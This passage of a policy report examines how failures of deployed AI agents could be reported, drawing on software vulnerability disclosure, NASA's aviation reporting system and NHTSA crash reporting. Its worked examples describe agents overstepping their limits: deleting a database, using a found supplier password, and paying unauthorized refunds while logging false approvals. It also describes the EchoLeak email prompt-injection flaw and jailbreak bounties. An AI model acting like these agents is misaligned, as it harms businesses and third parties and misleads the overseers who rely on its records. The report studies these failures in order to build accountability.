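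The deletion is a control incident because the agent went far beyond a configuration fix. The refunds qualify both because they were unauthorized transactions and because the false approvals undermined human oversight. The practices add the most in the supplier login case, since none of the six breach and cybersecurity laws clearly required the purchasing company to tell the supplier.

It is less certain whether the misdirected mail counts. If nobody asked the agent to send customer records, it took an uninstructed action. If an employee told it to send them and it chose the wrong address, the company might call this an ordinary mistake within the assigned task. But sending one client's records to another still breaks an obvious implicit policy, so the broader reading, which would include this case, seems better. The blocked command to wipe a server would be a near miss under the practices.

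The result in Europe could be different if the agent had a different job. Suppose a company uses a high-risk recruiting agent in 2028, and the agent mails applicants' files to the wrong employer. That could count as a serious incident if it violated the applicants' right to data protection. The company would then have to tell the vendor as well as the authorities, whereas the GDPR would require it to notify only the privacy regulator and perhaps the applicants.

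### Bills in Congress and the FTC's demands

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Congress has not passed any of them.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, could do the most to expose failures. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might learn of an event such as OpenAI's unauthorized message board without waiting for a report. They would not see most failures at ordinary deployers. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That could let the supplier sue the developer, but only if it found out about the login. Liability without a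 duty to notify victims could give a developer another reason to stay quiet.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is already using its existing powers to obtain records. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Axios reported that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

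A subpoena can force a company to hand over incident records it would never volunteer, even if a contract has a confidentiality clause. The FTC's authority over unfair or deceptive practices also covers most ordinary businesses. If the shop had promised customers that a person reviewed every refund, the false approvals could make that promise deceptive.

But the FTC needs a reason to investigate a particular shop. It also generally has to keep subpoenaed documents confidential, so other companies may learn nothing from them. An inquiry could also make companies more cautious about writing down what went wrong, as the Capital One ruling did, because an internal analysis of an agent failure is one of the first documents an investigator would request.

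## Vulnerability disclosure in software security

Most companies that run AI agents have no legal duty to report failures. In software security, reporting mostly became routine without such a duty. In the early 1990s, someone who found a security flaw could tell the vendor and hope for a fix, or publish it and risk a legal threat. Today many large vendors invite such reports, pay for some of them, and accept that the finder will eventually publish. Outside researchers forced much of this change by publishing flaws whether or not vendors were ready.

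### From silence to deadlines

The US government set up the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, after a self-copying program disabled thousands of computers. CERT collected reports of security flaws, passed them to vendors and issued public advisories. At first it usually waited to publish until the vendor had a fix, however long that took. A vendor could leave a flaw open for months without its customers knowing they were exposed.

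Frustrated researchers turned to Bugtraq, a mailing list started in 1993, where they posted full details of vulnerabilities, sometimes with working attack code, even when no fix existed. Supporters of this "full disclosure" thought only publicity made vendors act, while opponents said it left users defenseless against attackers who read the same list.

In October 2000, CERT adopted a compromise policy of normally publishing a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had fixed it. The practice of warning the vendor privately, then publishing after a fix or a deadline, became known as coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, began in 2014 with a 90-day deadline.

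Vendors resisted public disclosure. In 2005 the security researcher Michael Lynn quit his job so he could show a conference how to take over Cisco's routers. Cisco had the pages about his talk torn out of the conference books. Cisco and his former employer then took him to court, and he settled by agreeing not to discuss the material again. In January 2015 Google's Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft planned to release the fix. Microsoft complained that Google had put a deadline ahead of customers' safety. Google then added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a fix on the way.

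Shared names for flaws also helped. Since 1999 the nonprofit MITRE has run the CVE system, which gives each publicly known flaw a number, so that a researcher, a vendor and a customer can tell they are discussing the same one. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes the systems built around these numbers: standard product names, a list of types of weakness and a severity score. A company can use them to check whether it runs an affected product. These supporting systems only became formal in the mid-2000s.

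In 1995, Netscape started paying people who found flaws in its browser, and such "bug bounties" became common after 2010. Many programs now include a safe harbor, a written promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. HackerOne, which runs bounty programs for other companies, says such a promise is necessary because the law is unclear, for example about whether a researcher's test could count as a reportable data breach. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

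Governments mostly made disclosure compulsory after it had become normal. US civilian agencies must now have a policy for receiving vulnerability reports, and EU law requires software makers to adopt one.

### How EchoLeak went from a private report to a public warning

EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw that let an attacker extract data with a crafted email, shows how the process works.

1. In January 2025 researchers at the security company Aim worked out the attack. They could test it on their own copy of the product, with their own mailboxes, and didn't need any customer's records.
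2. They reported it privately to Microsoft and explained how to reproduce it.
3. Microsoft confirmed the flaw and rated it critical. It received the number CVE-2025-32711.
4. In May Microsoft changed the software on its own servers, which protected every customer at once. With most programs customers have to install the fix themselves.
5. On June 11, Aim published its explanation and Microsoft published an entry under the CVE number. Makers of other assistants could now check whether the same trick worked on theirs.

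A 90-day deadline would have run out around the end of April, before the fix, but Aim chose to wait. If it had published at that point, attackers could have used the method for days or weeks, though a firm deadline might also have made Microsoft move faster.

### Whether publication makes vendors faster

The economists Ashish Arora and Rahul Telang, with Ramayya Krishnan and Yubao Yang, tested whether publicizing a flaw leads vendors to patch it sooner in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). They combined flaws recorded by CERT with those from SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq, and measured how long each vendor took to release a patch. They estimated that making a flaw public raised the chance of a patch on any given day nearly two and a half times.

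For example, if a vendor had a 2% chance each day of patching a secret flaw, half of such flaws would still be open after about 34 days. At 5% a day, half would be patched within two weeks.

The effect of public disclosure on patching speed is hard to measure because people do not choose at random which flaws to publish. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) re-analyzed the team's released data from 2001 to 2003 and found that publicly disclosed flaws stayed open longer. Its explanation was that researchers tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, it concluded that private disclosure made patches 35% slower.

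That conclusion seems to come from misreading the blog's model. In a model of this kind, a positive coefficient means the patch arrives sooner, and the averaged coefficient for private disclosure is positive. At average severity, private disclosure goes with slower patches only for flaws from 2003. The model also explains little of the variation in patch times. The re-analysis therefore doesn't confirm the original finding, and it shows how much the results depend on separating the effect of publicity from the kind of flaw that gets published.

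Project Zero's record is consistent with the 2010 study. Vendors expect Project Zero to publish a flaw 90 days after reporting it, and they rarely miss that deadline. Of the 376 flaws it reported under the deadline from 2019 to 2021, vendors fixed 351, or 93%. The average fix took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. However, there is no comparison group, and a vendor may take a report from Google more seriously than one from a stranger.

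*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models why a deadline might be needed. A vendor pays to patch quickly but bears only part of the harm that a slow patch does to users, so it tends to take longer than is best for society. A body such as CERT can shorten the wait for a patch by choosing when to publish the vulnerability. In the model, neither permanent secrecy nor immediate publication is the best policy.

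### What early publication costs

Publishing a flaw also shows attackers where to look. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) measured this in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* using 14 honeypots, which are computers set up only to attract attacks. Nobody had a legitimate reason to contact these computers, so the researchers could identify attacks without relying on victims to notice and report them. They checked the traffic for attacks on 328 randomly chosen flaws in nine observation periods between November 2002 and December 2003, and found attacks on only 44.

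The researchers compared changes in attacks on published flaws with changes in attacks on flaws that were still secret. They estimated that publication added 0.74 attacks per computer per day. But one of the eight comparisons behind this average appears to treat a fall in attacks on published flaws, from 2.24 a day to 0.28, as a rise. Correcting it would reduce the estimate to about 0.25. A separate analysis, which controlled for fixed differences between flaws, gave 0.11. So publication probably did increase attacks, but by less than 0.74 per computer per day.

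The effect of patches is less clear. The first method found a drop in attacks when a vendor patched a known flaw, but the same correction would eliminate that drop, and the second method found a small rise. The researchers' model suggests why patches could either reduce or increase attacks. If a share *n* of computers has the flaw and a share *θ* of users has installed the patch, a random attack succeeds with probability *n*(1 − *θ*). A patch lowers that probability only as people install it, but attackers can study it immediately to learn what it repairs. The first attack came an average of 16 days after publication when a patch was available, and 40 days when none was.

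Project Zero changed its rules in 2021 to give users more time to update. If a vendor fixes a flaw within the 90-day deadline, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on software flaws that researchers had disclosed in full with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more of the target organizations, especially when many flaws came out at once. This supports delaying publication, but it only weakly supports permanent secrecy, because the total volume of attacks was the same under both kinds of disclosure.

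Some critics doubted that looking for flaws was worthwhile. Eric Rescorla argued in 2004 that software contained so many flaws that finding a few made it little safer, while each announcement helped attackers. Arora and colleagues cite his argument but do not settle it, because honeypots measure attacks, not whether software improves over time.

### Bounties that buy silence

Bug bounties also gave vendors a new way to keep flaws secret. In a private program, the company invites selected researchers and may require them to sign a nondisclosure agreement. A researcher who accepts a bounty can lose the right to publish, and therefore any means of pressing the vendor to fix the flaw.

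Uber used its bug-bounty program, which was meant to reward disclosure, to conceal a 2016 data breach. It paid the hackers through the program to keep quiet and had them sign NDAs that falsely stated they had not taken any data.

OpenAI pays researchers for "universal jailbreaks", prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on a whole set of dangerous biology questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) put all prompts, model responses, findings and communications under an NDA. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private program and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Secrecy is reasonable here because publishing a working prompt could help someone make a weapon. But because the NDA also covers findings, a participant could not easily tell the public that OpenAI had left a known weakness unfixed.

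Anthropic's rules for people who report vulnerabilities are looser. The company asks researchers to give notice before telling anyone else, but states, "We fully support researchers’ right to publicly disclose vulnerabilities they discover." Anthropic was stricter at first with partners in Project Glasswing, who use its Mythos model to find security flaws. They had to keep their findings inside the program until May 2026, when Anthropic allowed them to share findings with regulators, industry groups and the public if they followed responsible-disclosure standards, according to Quartz (2026).

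### The EU's new reporting duty

In the EU, some of this is no longer voluntary. Since September 11, 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report certain security problems in "products with digital elements", which include both hardware and software. The duty also covers products that were already on the market. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency, set out two triggers:

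- an actively exploited vulnerability, which means there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission
- a severe incident affecting the security of the product

The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, a final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. For a severe incident, it is due one month after the 72-hour notification. A single filing on a shared platform goes to a national response team and normally to ENISA. The national team then passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold, though it can delay doing so for security reasons in exceptional circumstances.

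Article 14 of the act also requires the manufacturer to inform affected users, and all users where appropriate. Most of the breach and incident laws discussed earlier don't require this. Once the manufacturer has fixed a vulnerability, ENISA adds it to a public European database.

The act still fits agents badly. It would not have required a vulnerability report for EchoLeak, because nobody had evidence that an attacker had used it. The database deletion involved no attacker, so it could count only as a severe incident, and a vendor might argue that its product worked normally and the customer had given it too much access. The manufacturer has the duty to report, but the company that lost its database has no duty to tell the manufacturer. An agent that runs entirely as a web service may also fall outside the act, which covers remote services mainly when a product needs them to function.

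ENISA plans to accept voluntary reports from anyone later, including reports of near misses. A company could then report a command that its agent nearly carried out. ENISA must also publish a report on trends every two years. The first is due by September 2028, which is a long wait for a company choosing an agent now.

### Proposals for reporting flaws in AI

The CVE system covers only exploitable weaknesses that harm a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, so a biased hiring model or an agent that pays refunds against policy may not qualify. Cattell and colleagues therefore propose "coordinated flaw disclosure", and define a flaw as unexpected model behavior outside the intent and scope of the model's design. This definition is narrower than the usual sense of a flaw in an agent, because it would not cover a company giving the agent the wrong permissions.

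Under this plan, the vendor publishes a system card stating the product's purpose and known faults. A user who sees behavior outside those limits submits the input, the output and an explanation. The vendor checks that the evidence supports the report, then decides whether the behavior contradicts the card. If the vendor rejects the report, the user can appeal to an independent panel, which can see confidential data that the vendor won't show the user. After a fix, an automated test reruns the submitted examples, because the fault may return in a later version of the model.

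The panel is the most useful part of the plan. If a vendor rejects a report about ordinary software, the researcher can publish a demonstration that others can run. With a model, the vendor may reply that the examples were unrepresentative, and it may be the only party with the data to prove it. For instance, one missed spam message shows almost nothing about a spam filter, because everyone expects the filter to make mistakes.

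The proposal's weakness is that vendors write the cards. One sample statement in it is that a model has no protections, so hidden instructions from attackers are out of scope. A vendor could write a similar statement about deleting files. Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a "common use" rule, which would bring a use into scope once enough customers had adopted it, even if the vendor hadn't intended it.

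In 2025, a larger group took up the idea in a paper with 34 authors, whose affiliations include Google, Microsoft, Hugging Face and several universities. Longpre and Appel summarize it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. The group proposes a standard flaw report with the system's details, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the policy it violates, and how often the bad output appears. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who followed the rules, and would accept anonymous reports about safety as well as security.

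The boldest proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would do for AI what CERT did for software. The center would send each flaw report to every affected developer, app maker and hosting service, and then to the public after a delay. Researchers often report a flaw to only one developer, even though many flaws "transfer", meaning that a trick that works on one model also works on others. Since so many agents depend on the same few models, one report could warn many vendors.

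Legal protection matters because AI companies can ban researchers as well as sue them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. A researcher who loses access to a model can no longer run the test, unlike someone studying a program they have downloaded.

### What developers have adopted

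Developers have adopted the bounties more readily than they have the independent institutions. In October 2025 Google started a bounty for AI flaws that covers "rogue actions" and pays up to $30,000 per report, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Google uses the term for attacks that change a victim's account or data, so the bounty may not cover an agent that misbehaves without an attacker.

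OpenAI (2026) went further in March with a bounty for safety problems that don't meet the definition of a security vulnerability. It covers potentially harmful actions by OpenAI's own agents if the report shows "plausible and material harm". The rules do not require an attacker for this category, so it could include the deletion. Reports of an attacker hijacking an agent qualify only if the attack works at least half the time. The bounty excludes ordinary jailbreaks. A refund agent that another vendor built on OpenAI's model would probably not count as an OpenAI product.

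HackerOne (2026) introduced a safe harbor specifically for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it promise to refrain from legal action over good-faith testing, waive some restrictive terms of service, and support a researcher if a third party sues. The promise covers only systems the company owns or controls, so if a test makes an agent log in to a supplier's system, the company can't waive the supplier's right to object.

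Anthropic has a channel for security flaws and says it has other mechanisms for safety issues. In May, its HackerOne page (Anthropic, 2026) showed that it had adopted the older safe harbor for security research, but the entry for the AI version was blank. That page belonged to a program that had stopped taking reports, so it is weak evidence about Anthropic's current policy. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond when CyberScoop asked for comment on HackerOne's framework.

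There is little sign that developers have accepted a coordination center or an independent panel. Either would take some control away from vendors, since a vendor that runs its own bounty decides what is in scope, what counts as proof and often when the finder may disclose the flaw. A center would also have to handle a large number of reports. GitHub says that submissions to bounty programs across the industry have grown significantly as tools including AI make it easier to look for flaws.

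### Where agents differ from ordinary software

Coordinated disclosure works because an outsider can find the problem. With agents, outsiders can often find a flaw but seldom see the event it causes. A researcher can leave a dummy password in a test file and watch whether a purchasing agent uses it, but can't see when an agent uses a real one inside a particular company. This helps explain why Kumar and colleagues' registry contains far more vulnerabilities and demonstrated attacks than failures without an attacker.

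| Event | What a researcher could test | What the vendor could change |
|---|---|---|
| The deletion | Whether the agent deletes a dummy database while fixing a configuration error | Require a person's approval for destructive commands |
| The refunds | Whether the agent pays against a sample policy and logs a false approval | Stop the agent from writing its own approval records |
| The supplier login | Whether the agent uses a password it happens to find | Limit the agent to credentials that the company assigned to it |
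| The misdirected mail | Whether the agent confuses clients with similar names | Ask for confirmation before sending records outside the company |

These tests would miss many rare failures. Suppose an agent deletes a database in one of every 1,000 tasks. A researcher who ran 100 tests would have about a 10% chance of seeing a deletion, and would need roughly 3,000 tests for a 95% chance. Customers who together ran 10,000 tasks a day would see about ten deletions daily, but each customer might see only one and take it for bad luck.

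A software flaw can also usually be reproduced and patched, while an agent's behavior may depend on one company's instructions, files and permissions. The vendor could therefore run the same task and see nothing wrong. Changing the model may require retraining, and the customer might not know which version it was using when the failure happened. But some good fixes don't change the model. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, for example, protects its customers from any agent with a token and from careless engineers. So a report that describes the agent's access is useful even if nobody can repeat the failure.

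The biggest difference between software flaws and AI agent failures is who can threaten to publish them. A security researcher gains a reputation, and perhaps a bounty, by publishing a flaw in someone else's product, but a company that deploys an AI agent would embarrass itself by publishing the agent's failure. A vendor that knows this has little reason to fear a 90-day disclosure deadline.

In the earlier worked example, a modest reward was enough to make the shop report in confidence, and a bounty could provide that reward. But if the vendor paid the bounty, it might fix the problem quietly without warning other shops. To prevent that, the bounty would have to come without an NDA, or the report would have to go to a body that could publish it.

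CERT is a better model than Project Zero for reporting AI agent failures. A deployer could give its logs to an independent coordinator, which would check them, look for similar reports and tell the vendor. After a deadline, the coordinator would publish the product's name and the fault without naming the deployer. Safe-harbor promises would need to cover deployers and their employees as well as outside testers, since today's promises mostly protect people who set out to look for flaws.

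The deadline could often be much shorter than 90 days. The delay is meant to keep attackers from using a flaw before users can protect themselves, and many agent failures give attackers nothing to use. On the day they hear about the deletion, other companies could check whether their own coding agent can reach their backups, without waiting for a vendor patch. The exceptions are failures an attacker could exploit, such as the supplier login.

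## Confidential reporting in aviation and crash reporting for automated cars

A company has little reason to publicize its own agent's failure, but two transport industries get people and companies to report against their own interest. US aviation promises pilots who report confidentiality and a waiver of penalties. The US road-safety regulator orders companies that make or operate automated cars to report crashes and can fine them if they don't.

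### Why pilots report to NASA

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew nearly hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport. The pilots told their company, but according to NASA (2021), it had no way to pass the warning to other airlines. That December, TWA Flight 514 hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Similarly, a company that finds a dangerous fault in its AI agent today can warn its own staff but has no established way to warn anyone else.

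The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting program in May 1975. But the FAA can also fine pilots and suspend their licenses. In *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, AOPA, a pilots' association, quotes the FAA's admission that this "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program". NASA took over receiving the reports in April 1976, and the program became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA knows a lot about flying and has no power to punish pilots. The FAA helps pay for the system but may not ask who filed a report or whom it concerns, and NASA may not reveal this information.

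### From a pilot's report to a public record

Suppose a pilot taxiing in heavy rain turns onto a closed strip of pavement beside a runway, then notices and turns back. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, which covers the Aviation Safety Reporting System up to December 2023, describes what happens if the pilot reports the mistake.

1. The pilot fills in a form online or mails a paper copy. The top part, called the ID strip, contains the pilot's name and address, and NASA stamps it with the date.
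2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics. If they see a continuing hazard, NASA can send an alert without names to an organization able to fix it, in this case the airport.
3. NASA combines the report with any others about the same event and decides whether it deserves full analysis. If so, an analyst may phone the pilot with questions.
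4. NASA removes everything that identifies the people and companies involved and returns the ID strip to the pilot as proof of filing.
5. After a final check, the record goes into a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

NASA can call the pilot because the system is confidential rather than anonymous, so NASA knows who the pilot is until it returns the identification strip. Follow-up calls would be especially useful for agent failures, since the first report might not mention what credentials the agent had or who had approved its actions.

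Because NASA destroys the original report, no court can later obtain it from the agency. Lawyers who discourage written reports after a cyberattack want similar protection, but NASA gets it while keeping the explanation of what happened. However, nobody can return to the original if a later case raises a new question, which could be a serious loss when an agent's behavior is hard to reproduce.

### The penalty waiver

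A pilot who files a report also gets some protection from the FAA. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

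The waiver applies even if the FAA learns about the mistake from someone else, so a pilot who suspects that a controller saw the wrong turn has a good reason to file. A similar reward made reporting worthwhile for the shop in the earlier worked example.

The waiver doesn't cover air traffic controllers, who come under a separate program, according to NASA. It also restricts only the FAA, so an airline can still discipline a pilot. Many airlines therefore run their own reporting programs, usually under an agreement among the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA, according to NASA's *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*.

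### What two million reports can and cannot show

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year it had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert, but some recipients do. After one in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge so pilots would not mistake the area for one in use. After another alert, the FAA arranged to correct a pilots' chart and a controllers' chart that showed different directions for circling at the same navigation beacon.

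These are NASA's own examples of success, and its briefing doesn't give the share of alerts that led to a change. But companies using agents could make similar small, cheap fixes, such as removing an agent's access to backups.

The number of reports does not show how dangerous flying is. Reports to ASRS fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. When reports rose again in 2023, NASA called the increase a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. That may be right, but more flying or more hazards could also raise the total.

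The number of reports also depends on the channels available. Rosenkrans (2012), in *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)*, described how air traffic controllers filed far more reports once they had their own program. If one airline's crews report 50 of their 100 mistakes and another's report 30 of 300, the first airline will appear worse even though its crews made fewer mistakes. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* therefore advises caution about any statistical claim based only on how common a type of report is.

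The public database also includes only some of the reports. In an older article, InvestigateWest reported that staff fully processed about 20% of reports and that the program's funding had been flat since 1997. Without enough skilled analysts, a similar system for AI agents could collect thousands of reports and publish few of them.

### Europe's duty to report, with protection

EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, makes much of this reporting compulsory. Pilots, controllers, maintenance engineers and others must report, within 72 hours, any event that is on an official list and may pose a significant risk to safety. Their employer normally has another 72 hours to tell the national authority. The event doesn't have to cause harm, so many near misses count. Staff can report other concerns voluntarily.

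The company must then investigate. If it finds a safety risk, it must send the authority preliminary results within 30 days and should normally send final results within three months. These results are much more useful for learning than the brief descriptions that most breach laws require.

The regulation also bars employers from punishing staff for what they report, and generally bars national authorities from bringing proceedings over an unintentional violation that they know about only from a report. Neither protection covers willful misconduct or a severe disregard of an obvious risk, and the protection from proceedings is subject to national criminal law. An engineer at a bank who reported improper refunds would benefit more from the European protections than from the American waiver, because the engineer would mainly fear punishment by the employer.

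The public learns less from the EU's system than from ASRS, however. Anyone can search the de-identified reports in ASRS, but access to the EU's central database is restricted, and most people see only published summaries.

### The order on automated cars

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. It used its existing power to demand information from manufacturers, so it didn't need a new law. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and driver assistance that steers and controls speed but needs an attentive driver. By May 2026 the order named 106 companies, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The order doesn't require car owners to report.

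The table shows the current rules, from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

| Event | Automated driving system | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to the hospital, an air bag deployment, or a collision with someone such as a pedestrian or cyclist | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Within five days | No report |
| Only property damage | By the 15th of the next month, if the damage exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated car hit something | No report |
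| A near miss | No report | No report |

The five days begin when the company receives notice of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if the company hasn't verified the claim. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations, compared with a maximum of $1 million under California's SB 53.

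Under the order, a crash counts if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand, whether or not it caused the crash. This is valuable because a company can't avoid reporting by blaming the driver. Under a comparable rule for agents, Amazon would have had to report the Kiro outage even though it blamed an engineer, and the argument about the cause would have come later.

### How companies withheld the narratives

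NHTSA publishes the reports every month. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the files name the company and give the car's model, the month of the crash, the road conditions and a narrative of what happened. But a company can claim that three items are confidential business information: the version of the automated system, whether the car was operating in the conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative. Companies could already claim confidentiality for these items in the order's first year (Inside Global Tech, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting*, 2021).

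To withhold a narrative, a company ticks a box, brackets the text it considers confidential, and sends NHTSA a letter justifying the claim. The public version shows a redaction notice in place of that text. NHTSA tells companies to keep their claims narrow, but it withholds the text until its chief counsel rules on the claim, so even a weak claim can keep a narrative private for months. NHTSA can't show the text to state governments either.

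Tesla claimed confidentiality in its crash reports for its robotaxis in Austin, Texas. Electrek reported in May 2026 that Tesla had refiled its reports on 17 crashes, dating from July 2025 to March 2026, without those claims. Until then, readers could not tell whether a crash was a serious software failure or a minor collision that another driver had caused.

In at least two of the crashes, a remote human operator appears to have been driving, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. One operator drove a car over a curb and into a metal fence. Without the narratives, someone counting the crashes would probably have blamed the software for these, when the more useful question was how safely Tesla's remote operators could drive.

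Mandatory reporting therefore doesn't by itself inform the public. NHTSA had the full reports, but outsiders couldn't see the part that explained the failures. Gag clauses in health-record contracts have a similar effect when they stop doctors from showing others the screen they are complaining about. A reporting law for agents could have the same weakness if it let vendors classify the account of what an agent did as a trade secret.

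Compulsory reports don't produce reliable failure rates either. Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many cars they have or how far the cars drive. A manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data will also learn of more crashes than one that has to wait for owners to complain. Similarly, an AI agent vendor that keeps session records could look worse than one that deletes them.

### How the order has changed

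The order originally gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes. In 2023, NHTSA introduced a five-day deadline for less serious ones (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). The 2025 amendment removed the one-day deadline and relaxed other duties. For example, companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to report.

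Reuters reported in late 2024 that one of Donald Trump's transition teams had recommended eliminating the order, according to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* (2025). Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep it but objected that the new version exempted some crashes and did little about underreporting. *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, found the order's basic structure unchanged.

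In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged. It declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. It estimated that companies would spend 19,208 hours a year complying with the existing order, or about two hours per report, down from 31,319 hours under the previous version. That is a small burden for an industry of this size, and NHTSA says the reports on driver assistance alone have informed numerous investigations. The agency plans to turn the order into a regulation, which would be harder to withdraw. Unless it does so or renews the order, the reporting duty will end in April 2028.

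### What Wei and Heim recommend for AI

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power, medicines, pesticides and dams. Wei and Heim found that few systems both help an industry learn from its failures and hold companies accountable for them, because the two goals require different designs. People are reluctant to send a candid account of a mistake to an agency that might fine them for it. Wei and Heim suggest that the two goals may require separate systems.

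In the industries studied, compulsory reports usually cover severe harm and go to a regulator. Voluntary systems can also collect near misses, which are far more common than severe harm. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. A non-regulatory agency such as NASA often has an advantage in collecting voluntary reports because people have less to fear from reporting to it.

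Wei and Heim also want clear definitions, since companies take advantage of vague ones. Some state breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies did not report its theft even when the thieves also took the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. If an AI incident law exempted "user error", companies would probably use the exemption to avoid reporting too.

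Their study also gives a reason to doubt that aviation's success will transfer to AI. The Federal Railroad Administration copied ASRS and had NASA run the system, but only 23 of about 800 US railroads took part, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. A railroad has to join before its employees can use the system, whereas a pilot can report to ASRS without the airline's permission. A reporting system for AI agents that required companies to join first could easily have low participation too.

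Wei and Heim list further obstacles for AI. Developers compete closely and are reluctant to share technical information. Unions help run some of aviation's other reporting programs, but the AI industry has almost no unions. AI failures also occur in many industries, each with its own regulator or none. Wei and Heim did not weigh the costs of reporting against its benefits, and their comparison can't prove which feature made a system succeed. But the railroad case is strong evidence that a trusted custodian is not enough to make one succeed.

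### What companies running agents have and lack

The two transport schemes rely on conditions that mostly don't exist for companies running agents.

| Condition | Pilots in the US | Automated cars | Companies running agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted custodian | NASA | Not needed, because the regulator compels reports | No established one |
| Legal protection for those who report | A waiver of FAA penalties | Very little | Patchy, and mostly for reports of lawbreaking |
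| Professionals with a license to lose | Yes | No, but companies face fines and recalls | Rarely |
| A regulator with power over the whole industry | The FAA | NHTSA | No, although some industries, such as banking, have one |

The custodian would be the easiest part to supply. NIST could fill the role because it does not regulate companies and already works on AI incidents, and Wei and Heim note that members of Congress have proposed a voluntary reporting system there. The custodian would need a common format for the reports. Pustozerova and colleagues found no reporting standard for security incidents involving agents, whereas ASRS analysts have a detailed set of codes for classifying what went wrong.

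Legal protection is harder to provide, because the FAA's waiver helps only people the FAA could punish. The engineer who finds the 300 refunds has no license to protect and worries about being fired, while the shop worries about its customers and lawsuits. Equivalent protection would have to bar employers from retaliating, as the EU's aviation rules do, and keep the report out of court. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were kept out of court. SAFE, a proposal for sharing agent incidents anonymously, borrows from aviation and will also need to settle what to offer people who report.

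Copying ASRS too closely could also exclude the supplier login. The ASRS waiver doesn't cover crimes, and a lawyer might worry that using someone else's password to enter a supplier's system was a crime. The deletion and the refunds would be easier to cover.

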